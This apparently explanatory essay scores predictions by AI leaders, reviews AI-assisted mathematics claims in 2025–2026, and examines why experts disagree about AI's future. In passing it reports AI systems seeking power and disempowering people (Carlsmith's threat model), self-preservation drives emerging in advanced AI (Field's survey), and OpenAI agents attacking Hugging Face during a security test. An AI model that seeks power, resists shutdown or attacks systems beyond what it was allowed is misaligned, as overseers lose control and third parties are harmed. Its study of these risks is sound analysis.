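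| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence is possible "in a few thousand days" but "may take longer" | None | Too vague to score |
| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025 agents may "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Too vague to score |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90% of the code" | September 2025 | Miss for the industry, disputed for Anthropic |
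| Amodei, March 2025 | In 12 months, AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Miss, though he said "may" |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | May 2030 | Open |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Hit |

Of the ten predictions in the table, five missed, two came true, two are too vague to judge and one is still open. The table can't show how often the four men are wrong, because it lists famous predictions and bad ones tend to become famous. Some of the most confidently worded predictions had the worst results. Musk said "for sure", and Hinton called his prediction "completely obvious". If "for sure" means 99%, Musk's robotaxi forecast has a Brier score of 0.98, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have got by answering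 50%.

In 2016 Hinton told his audience that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He added that it might take ten years, but that longer deadline has also passed, and hospitals still employ radiologists to read scans. In 2025, American training programs offered a record number of radiology places. Part of his mistake was about the job, which also includes talking to patients and advising other doctors. In one study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only about a third of their time interpreting images. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair correction, but a hospital that had followed his original advice would have been short of doctors by then.

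Musk has moved his deadline without admitting that he missed it. In 2020 he expected AI to be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In 2024 he said AI would probably surpass any single human in 2025, and in January 2026 he said this might happen by the end of that year, or in 2027 at the latest. He never named a test for whether it had happened, but he can't have thought it happened in 2025 if he was still predicting it in 2026.

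Amodei's prediction about code is the hardest to score because he didn't say whose code he meant. He was answering a question about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, so most listeners would have taken him to mean the software industry. A month later Google, which has been quick to adopt AI, put its own share at well over 30%. In October 2025 Amodei said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it works with. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thought AI had probably written less than 90% of all the code Anthropic actually adopted. In January 2026, ten months after the prediction, an Anthropic spokesperson put the share at 70% to 90%. Even at Anthropic, which sells one of the best coding tools, the share was therefore at or below the 90% that most listeners would have understood Amodei to forecast for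 the whole industry within six months.

The two vague predictions are worse in one respect, because nothing could count against them. Altman's "few thousand days" might mean 2030 or 2049, and he allowed for longer. Hinton recently warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams. His warning has the same defect, because nobody could observe the day on which action became too late.

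### The Erdős problems

Predictions at least concern the future. In October 2025, staff at OpenAI made a false claim about something their model had already done.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website and marks which are open. After researchers used GPT-5 to look for existing work on the open problems, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others.

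GPT-5 had found papers in which mathematicians had already solved the ten problems. Bloom had not known about these papers. He called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site means only that he is unaware of a solution. Demis Hassabis called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted his post, as did Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had made a similar claim. Bubeck acknowledged that the model had found only solutions that were already in the literature.

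Bubeck had described an earlier find of the same kind correctly, writing that GPT-5 had found that someone had solved a listed problem 20 years before. OpenAI therefore already had an accurate account within the company, and the claim became exaggerated as people repeated it. Finding a forgotten paper that the list's maintainer had missed is useful work, and an accurate post would have been impressive enough.

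The correction came quickly because the claim was about specific, numbered problems that Bloom knew. In September 2026 OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, but it didn't say which. Mathematicians complained that they could not verify the results without seeing proofs, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

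### How a claim becomes a checked result

A proof can be wrong even when a famous mathematician announces it. In 2018 Michael Atiyah, one of the great mathematicians of his time, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread among whole numbers. He presented five pages that relied on another unpublished paper. Daniel Litt, a mathematician quoted in Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof*, judged the proof incorrect "or at best far from complete".

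Traditionally, specialists check a proof by reading it line by line, often for months. Many people who produce proofs with AI now also write them in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. They state the theorem and write the argument as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* answers the worry that one computer is checking another's work. The kernel applies fixed rules rather than guessing as a language model does, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

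The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem in the file is the famous one. Suppose someone claims to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. The kernel will accept the proof, since every even number above 2 is 1 plus another odd number, but the result will be worthless. An author can also leave a step unfinished or assume the hard part without proving it. A check therefore has to cover the statement and the assumptions as well as the logic.

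#### The Riemann Hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. No outsider had yet confirmed that the files were correct, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* suggested that a review could take weeks.

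Confirmation took a day, and on November 21 the organization that develops Lean and the one that maintains Mathlib, its main library of definitions and theorems, certified both the statement and the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument. The checkers ran on an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of the checks. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that by November 22 all 175,187 modules had compiled and two comparison tools had matched the main theorems to their intended statements, though some repeat checks were still running.

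The theorem is therefore almost certainly true, and the evidence for it is far better than Atiyah's. Some critics, including Common Dreams, were still calling the claim unverified after the certification, which is the kind of outdated statement proponents complain about.

But the announcement is about more than the theorem, and checking the proof doesn't show how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge steered it toward an approach based on a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov, and he credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end. He has not published his prompts or how much computing he used, so it is unclear exactly who did what, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out. The evidence supports the claim that an expert who had prepared for this problem for years could solve it with Claude, but not that Claude could have solved it alone or with an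 ordinary mathematician.

No one fully understands the proof, including Alpöge. He claimed to have a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later said the claim was a joke and apologized. He also conceded that the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". One team has reportedly cut the code to about 76,000 lines (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Brian Conrad of Stanford, who called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Conrad was objecting to how Alpöge did mathematics, which gives no reason to doubt the result.

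This is one of seven "Millennium" problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The institute's rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of December 4, 2026, the institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expected the journey to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous.

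#### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

Two earlier claims by OpenAI are less secure. In September 2026 the company announced a solution to another Millennium problem, on whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalizing and verifying it took another 17. The result concerns a fluid with an outside force acting on it, which the official statement of the prize problem allows.

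The Clay Mathematics Institute first wrote, in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), that the problem had "apparently been settled". In December it spoke of "claims" that the problem had been settled. According to UA.News' *Інститут Клея не вирішив, чи дати $1 млн за розв’язання гіпотези Рімана*, which relays a BBC report, humans have not yet verified the Navier-Stokes solution as confidently as the Riemann proof.

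There is also a dispute over originality. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem for a year and posted related results the same day. The L.A. Times reports that a mathematician who had worked on it with the help of an OpenAI system came close to accusing the company of plagiarism. OpenAI denied this, but said it could not rule out that anonymized data from such use had helped improve its models. Even a perfect proof would not settle whether the result was original, which matters to anyone who cites it as evidence of what AI can do unaided.

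On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from about 4,000 problems it had given an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three of them within a day. A wrong plus or minus sign had invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reported that OpenAI revised 14 others, and that a representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification.

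After a day, OpenAI had found faults in 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or about 2%. That would be an excellent rate for unreviewed mathematics, but nobody can yet say how many errors remain in the half that OpenAI had not fully verified. A proponent who says that AI has solved "hundreds of open problems" may well be right, but for now it is more careful to say that OpenAI has published hundreds of claimed solutions, many with machine-checked proofs.

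### What a 10% chance of extinction means

Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Nobody can check that estimate, and he has described it as gut feeling. Michael Vermeer objects that such "prophecies" rest on untestable assumptions, and that the public receives them as quantitative forecasts from people with the expertise to make them.

Marcus adds that most of the insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields in which they imagine the catastrophe happening. A writer at Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, agrees and also calls the percentages "bullshitting and spitballing", arguing that the people who offer them have no framework for assigning a probability.

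Marcus's point is a good one, but it applies to both sides. An AI researcher may not know how hard it is to make and spread a deadly virus, and a virologist may not know how much an AI system could help. Neither can assess every step alone, so a confident "no" from the virologist needs as much support as a confident "yes" from the researcher.

Defenders of the numbers usually reply that a rough figure is easier to challenge than a vague word. Evidence for this dates from 1951, when American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they all agreed to that wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

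A number, unlike a phrase such as "a serious risk", also has specific consequences that people can dispute. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade implies an average risk of at least 1% a year, about 90 times an average American's yearly risk of dying on the road. A skeptic can ask Hubinger whether he really believes the risk is that high, and he can explain why he does.

The reply is much stronger when a forecaster shows how they reached the number. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did so in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He divided a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied:

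0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The first figure is the chance that people can build sufficiently capable AI by then, and the fifth is the chance that AI systems seeking power would disempower nearly everyone. An expert on pandemics or war who puts the fifth at 4% instead of 40% gets a total of half a percent, which makes it clear which estimate is in dispute. This answers much of Marcus's objection, because people from different fields can each challenge the step they understand.

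The method doesn't answer Vermeer's objection. If each of Carlsmith's six probabilities is lowered by a fifth, from 0.65 to 0.52 for example, the total falls from about 5% to 1.3%, and no experiment can show which set is right. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to above 10%. So the method makes disagreements easier to locate without making the total reliable. Most of the percentages in the news aren't calculated this way. When Hinton or Hubinger gives a bare number, listeners learn how worried he is, which is worth knowing, but the number should carry little more weight than the reasons given with it.

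### What proponents can say in reply

Proponents can fairly complain that critics who remember the mockery overlook what happened next. In May 2026, seven months after the embarrassment over the Erdős problems, OpenAI announced that one of its models had actually resolved one, the unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes it as the first time an LLM had settled a somewhat famous problem. The unnamed "more than 100" results of September were followed in October by papers that mathematicians could read. Anthropic's engineers did come to rely on AI for most of their code, though later than Amodei's wording implied.

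Caution has also produced bad forecasts. In October 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, speculated that people and AI together might prove the Riemann Hypothesis by 2050, and the proof came about a month later. Altman's 2021 essay was right about legal documents and medical advice, but it put new scientific discoveries by AI decades away. In mathematics, at least, someone who dismissed every company claim in 2026 would have done worse than someone who believed most of them and waited for them to be checked.

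This defense works well for the general direction of proponents' claims but poorly for claims that included a date or a number. Weil's post was false when he wrote it, and a different model's success in 2026 doesn't make it true. If critics have to update their facts when a new model arrives, proponents can't use that model to justify their claims about an older one.

The other defense is that AI companies publish results that hurt them. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3, then its newest reasoning model, gave made-up answers to 33% of a set of questions about people, against 16% for the older o1. In January 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those who had help from AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, against 67% for those without it. OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had posed to get its 722 manuscripts,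 so readers could see that it had published only a selection of the results.

Companies choose what to release, so their reports of unfavorable results can't establish that they disclose everything. Such reports are still better evidence of candor than warnings about extinction. OpenAI reported that its new model made things up twice as often as the old one, which is hard to read as bragging. Warnings about extinction are more ambiguous. According to a leaked draft, the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering cautioned that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity". The L.A. Times columnist thought this might be simple prudence or "doom-bragging", a way to advertise how powerful the product is.

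## The case that the disagreement is about assumptions, not data

By late 2026, better evidence had narrowed the dispute between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander. They agreed that AI systems were very capable but still disagreed about where the technology was heading. Some scholars think skeptics and proponents differ less over data than over their assumptions about intelligence, history and how technology develops. If so, two honest, careful and well-informed people can read the same announcement and end up disagreeing more.

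In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini argue in detail that the disagreement is about assumptions rather than data. They ask why people disagree about whether advanced AI will transform society, leaving aside whether it would do good or harm. They call those who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics", and trace the disagreement to three questions that, in their view, nobody can settle by scientific proof.

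### Intelligence, time and the shape of progress

One question is whether anything that isn't alive can be intelligent, and whether we could tell. Fisher and Severini name the philosopher John Searle as someone who would say no, because he takes intelligence to be a product of biology. A person with that view has no reason to give it up when a model proves a famous theorem, since they would say the machine has only processed symbols. But this question probably matters less to the practical dispute than Fisher and Severini suggest, because a program that could do most office work would put people out of jobs whether or not it was intelligent.

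People also disagree about how far back and how far ahead a forecaster should look. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, starts his trend with the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and extends it to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and machine intelligence to merge. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years. Most of what Kurzweil expects comes later than that, so the two could agree about today's AI products and still make very different forecasts.

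The third question is what path technology follows. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off, in an S-shaped curve. He argues that a steeper curve always follows, so progress as a whole is exponential. Theodore Modis, whose early data Kurzweil used, replies that progress as a whole is also an S-curve, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of that curve for endless growth.

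Past data are a poor guide to which of them is right. If C is the ceiling and x is a quantity that grows exponentially, the standard S-curve is:

height = C × x / (1 + x)

Early on, an S-curve is almost the same as exponential growth. When the S-curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, an exponential that matched its early years is only 11% too high. At half the ceiling, the exponential is twice as high as the S-curve. If the measurements are noisy, an observer may not notice the slowdown until growth is well on its way to stopping.

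Forecasters have gone wrong with both exponential curves and S-curves. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, though he called the figure notional. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92%. These failures count against their claim that such questions lie beyond proof, because events can refute an assumption about growth once a forecaster names a ceiling or a date.

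Fisher and Severini divide each camp into a strong and a weak variant, according to how much uncertainty its members accept.

| Position | View of the long-term future | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalist | AI will inevitably transform society | Ray Kurzweil |
| Weak transformationalist | It probably will, if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible | Nick Bostrom, a philosopher |
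| Weak skeptic | Long-range forecasts are possible, but the transformationalists use the wrong model of growth | Theodore Modis |
| Strong skeptic | Nobody can usefully predict technology that far ahead | Margaret Boden, a philosopher |

Strong transformationalists are certain about the future, but skeptics are called strong when they decline to describe it. Weak transformationalists and weak skeptics have more in common with each other, because they all make forecasts that could turn out wrong.

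### Who has more to prove

Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry the heavier burden of argument. They write that anyone who expects AGI soon must argue that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognizable, that history will go on working much as it has, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. The stronger claim, that AGI is inevitable, requires certainty about all of these. This is a sound objection to anyone who makes that claim, and Fisher and Severini quote Sam Altman describing the coming future as "unstoppable". They add that believing AGI is inevitable can help bring it about, since companies and governments that believe this will race to build it first.

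The objection is much weaker against people who think a transformation is likely rather than certain. Someone who gives each of the three claims an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, still gets a 51% chance that all three are true. A transformation also doesn't require all three. A machine can have large effects before anyone agrees that it is intelligent, and steady progress could reach human-level ability, just later. Fisher and Severini also suspect that Kurzweil's way of thinking influenced the expert surveys Bostrom relied on. They may be right, but that wouldn't show that the experts' forecasts are wrong.

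How much skeptics have to prove depends on what they claim. Those who say that nobody can know have little to prove, but if nobody can know, they can't call a transformation unlikely either. A claim that AGI will not arrive before 2060 covers more than thirty years of research, so anyone who makes it has to identify an obstacle that will last that long.

Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so it takes ever more researchers to maintain the same rate of discovery. A transformationalist can accept that figure and reply that AI will supply the researchers. Acemoglu argues that where nobody has a good measure of success, AI must learn by imitating people and so will not outdo them. Recent successes in mathematics don't refute him, because proof-checking programs measure success exactly. Management would be a fairer test because success there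 is harder to measure.

So anyone who is certain has the most to prove, and Fisher and Severini are right that this includes strong transformationalists. But Fisher and Severini haven't shown that a transformationalist who says "probably" has more to prove than a skeptic who says "probably not".

### From a capable model to a changed society

Two works from April 2025 start from very different assumptions about how AI's abilities turn into social effects. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the scenario whose dates Pinker later confused. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published two weeks later, is by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists whom Benjamin Riley assigned to his "Princeton School" of skeptics.

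In *AI 2027*, AI's effect on AI research matters most. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses each model to help build the next. By early 2026, its researchers make progress on algorithms 50% faster than they would without AI. In March 2027, the company has a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed.

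*AI 2027* estimates that this workforce would quadruple the pace of algorithmic progress rather than make research thousands of times faster, because more coding brings diminishing returns and other parts of research become bottlenecks. It also estimates that about half of AI progress comes from algorithms and the rest from extra computing power. If computing power kept growing at the same rate, overall progress would be about two and a half times as fast. In the story, that is still enough for AI to surpass all humans at all tasks by the end of 2027.

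The AI 2027 team was less sure of its dates than many readers supposed, and thought the final stretch might plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland explained that they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Alexander, who also worked on it, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", the stage at which AI rapidly improves itself, had already moved from 2027 to 2028. If the story's dates are off by a year, that will be only weak evidence against its assumptions.

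Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process differently, into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as LLMs, and innovation turns these into products, such as code editors built on LLMs. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the social process by which such use spreads, which may require firms, customs and laws to change. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model does little to speed up the later stages. Air traffic controllers still depend on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy, as electricity did, but over decades.

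They restated the argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in a September 2025 guide to the essay. They explained that they had said little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own design, because they believe the important limits lie outside the system. A new drug designed by a smarter AI still has to wait for patients to try it and regulators to approve it.

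The two accounts therefore conflict over whether AI must be widely adopted before it can change society. In *AI 2027*, the decisive work takes place inside one company, so slow adoption by hospitals and offices doesn't matter. Narayanan and Kapoor write that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed".

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence against their view of risks, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a security test, not as part of a product. If they replied that running agents on that scale is already a kind of deployment, then much of what happens inside OpenBrain would count as deployment too, and public adoption would offer less protection than they suggest. They have a stronger case on benefits and social effects in general. They point out that Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from 2021, was strikingly accurate about the technology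 but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he has conceded.

In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander and his colleagues disputed six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI safely without first giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor thought Alexander's group mostly talked past them, because it treated self-improvement as a crux and they did not. The two groups disagree less about the near future. In a joint essay, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), they agreed that AI works mostly as an ordinary tool until strong AGI exists.

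#### A dispute about the present

The camps also disagree about how fast people are adopting AI now, which can be measured. Enthusiasts point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these were curious early users, and that a year later the total had apparently only doubled. They care about how many people use a tool, for how long and for what. They cite a survey in which 12% of American doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

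AI as Normal Technology also said that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used a reasoning model on a given day before GPT-5, but left out that this figure covered only free users. One commenter accepted several of its criticisms but thought it underestimated the speed of adoption, because AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost any other companies' in history.

Revenue from AI can rise sharply while most doctors change little about how they work, so both sides may be citing true figures. Which figure matters more depends on one's assumptions about how technology changes society, and in that respect the dispute is about assumptions. But better data would narrow this part of the dispute. Researchers could measure hours of use, kinds of use and results, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves complain that the field spends too much effort on prediction and too little on measuring the present.

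### Definitions that let both sides win

Definitions of AGI vary so much that a system can qualify under one and fail under another. Fisher and Severini define AGI as AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. A generous reader could say that it arrived years ago. Severin Field, who surveyed AI experts, defines it as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. People could still disagree about whether a system meets this stricter definition, because it doesn't specify how much help from human experts the system may have.

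In *AGI is not a milestone*, a post from May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no threshold of ability will bring sudden effects. They also think that even after someone had built AGI, we might not know it. They describe their own thesis as almost a tautology, but they also make the bold claim that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

Readers also disagree about what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by "normal." *Understanding AI as a social technology*, published on Programmable Mutter, takes them to mean that AI is very unlikely to change the human condition fundamentally. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes them to expect gradual progress over a few decades toward something very like AGI, able to replace people in much of what they do. If AI did most jobs by 2050, Narayanan and Kapoor would have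 been wrong on the first reading and right on the second. They admit that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title, but doubt it would have made their point.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, which sounds easy to test. Alexander objected that evolution did not select for the best possible forecasters, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they don't define human ability by biology, but include the tools people use, which may include AI.

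Suppose an AI system has a Brier score of 0.12 in a future contest, experts working without AI have 0.16, and experts with AI have 0.12. Alexander could say that the AI had beaten the humans. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that trained humans had kept up. Both would be reporting the scores correctly. They could avoid the dispute, without a long or philosophical discussion, by agreeing before the contest on who will take part, what tools they may use and how large a lead counts.

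### How the same evidence moves two people

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, makes it possible to separate what people believed at the start from how they treat evidence. It is easiest to state in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

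Suppose one person gives the claim that AI will do most office work by 2040 a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and another gives it 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. Then a large company lets AI agents run its accounts department for a year without a serious error. Both think this was three times as likely to happen if the claim is true as if it is false. The first person's odds rise to 3 to 9, which is 25%, and the second person's rise to 9 to 2, about 82%.

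If the first person instead thinks the evidence is worthless, because one department isn't a guide to other offices, their odds don't change. The two people's estimates are then 10% and 82%. The table continues the example with more evidence of equal strength.

| Pieces of evidence | Starts at 60% and counts them | Starts at 10% and counts them | Starts at 10% and dismisses them |
|---|---|---|---|
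| 0 | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 82% | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 93% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 98% | 75% | 10% |
| 4 | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 96% | 10% |

Two people who begin 50 points apart and agree about the evidence are 57 points apart after one piece of it, but less than four points apart after five. If one of them dismisses the evidence, they are almost 90 points apart after five pieces. Agreement on what counts as evidence therefore matters more in the long run than where each person starts, although this may not be apparent after one piece.

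The same evidence can even move people in opposite directions. The first person might think the trial was three times as likely if the claim was false, perhaps because only a struggling industry would stage such a demonstration. Their estimate would then fall from 10% to under 4%. Narayanan and Kapoor report something like this in the dispute over adoption, where each side seems to grow more certain as more evidence comes out.

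The example assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, and in AI they seldom are. An extreme starting point can also outweigh a lot of evidence. Someone who starts at a probability of one in a million reaches only about one in 4,000 after five pieces of evidence that both sides accept, and someone who is completely certain never moves. This is why people with the strongest views in both camps are so hard to persuade.

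Narayanan and Kapoor are a real example of people giving evidence no weight. They told readers that disappointment with GPT-5 was no reason to agree with them, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to disagree, because they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities grow fast. They deserve credit for not using evidence that seemed to help them. But since they set aside the kind of evidence their opponents rely on most, they should say what would change their minds. They have partly done so by conceding that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and by planning a project to detect when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields.

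### Do people simply not know the other side's arguments?

A simpler explanation for the dispute is that many people have never read or heard their opponents' arguments. If so, they need to read those arguments more than they need to debate the nature of history. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for evidence of this among people who work on AI.

He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% did research on AI safety. They rated how familiar they were with four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

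Field found two clusters of opinion in the answers. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could switch them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. This fits Fisher and Severini's idea that beliefs about AI come in bundles. But Field identified the clusters by which answers went together, and he would have seen much the same pattern if opinions ran along a single scale from relaxed to worried, with many people in the middle.

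Field also found large gaps in the experts' knowledge. "Instrumental convergence" is the argument behind the paperclip story, that very different goals lead to some of the same subgoals. 63% of the experts had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. 58% were unfamiliar with "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors.

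People who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. The most concerned people knew slightly less about machine learning, so both camps had gaps in their knowledge.

These results support the rival explanation less than Field suggests. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risk was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. It also doesn't show which came first, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. And people can know an argument without knowing its technical name. Most of the experts were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI. *The Economics of p(doom)*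 (2025) nevertheless cites Field as having shown that the disagreement "follows partly from" differences in exposure.

The sample is another weakness. People who care about AI risk were probably more likely to answer the survey, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship program that funded it. The average scores Field reports for the safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them.

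Field also tested this more directly by randomly assigning each participant one of four short readings, including a passage on AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. He then asked about the nine statements again. Concern about catastrophe rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people answered the second time, about 22 for each reading, so he could easily have missed a modest effect. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read also can't convey much of an argument that fills books.

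Ignorance of the other side's case may still explain much of the disagreement among working researchers, many of whom have had no reason to study these questions, but it doesn't explain well why the people who lead the debate disagree. Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and Alexander have read one another's work, and several of them have debated in person. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters who disagreed about extinction stayed far apart after weeks of structured argument. Both groups know their opponents' arguments and still disagree about how much weight to give the evidence.

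## What experts, superforecasters and the public predict

The people who argue about AI in public are a small and unusual group, so surveys are the main way to learn what most AI researchers and members of the public expect. Both skeptics and proponents quote these surveys, usually one number at a time, and they often misunderstand what the number means.

### A panel that answers every month

The most ambitious of the surveys is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025 and plans to run for at least three years. The same people get five or six forecasting questions about once a month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe how the panel works and report its first three rounds in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Their team includes Arvind Narayanan, the skeptic who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.

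Those rounds included 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute looked for people a government would be likely to consult. It invited the most-cited computer scientists, people who wrote top-rated conference papers, economists who study technology, contributors to major AI models, and staff of leading policy organizations. Experts could also recommend colleagues.

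The 60 superforecasters came through Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts. Most had finished in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence agency. Most of the panel's 1,400 members of the public had taken an active part in the institute's earlier online studies. Few older Republicans or people without a college education had joined, so the institute recruited more of both.

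To correct for known imbalances in who replied, the institute then weighted the answers of the experts and the public, but not those of the superforecasters. For instance, it gave less weight to experts with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, because they made up 28% of the experts who answered the first round but only 14% of those the institute had set out to survey. It gave more weight to staff of the top AI labs, because they made up 18% of the target group but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues found that weighting made no substantial difference to the results.

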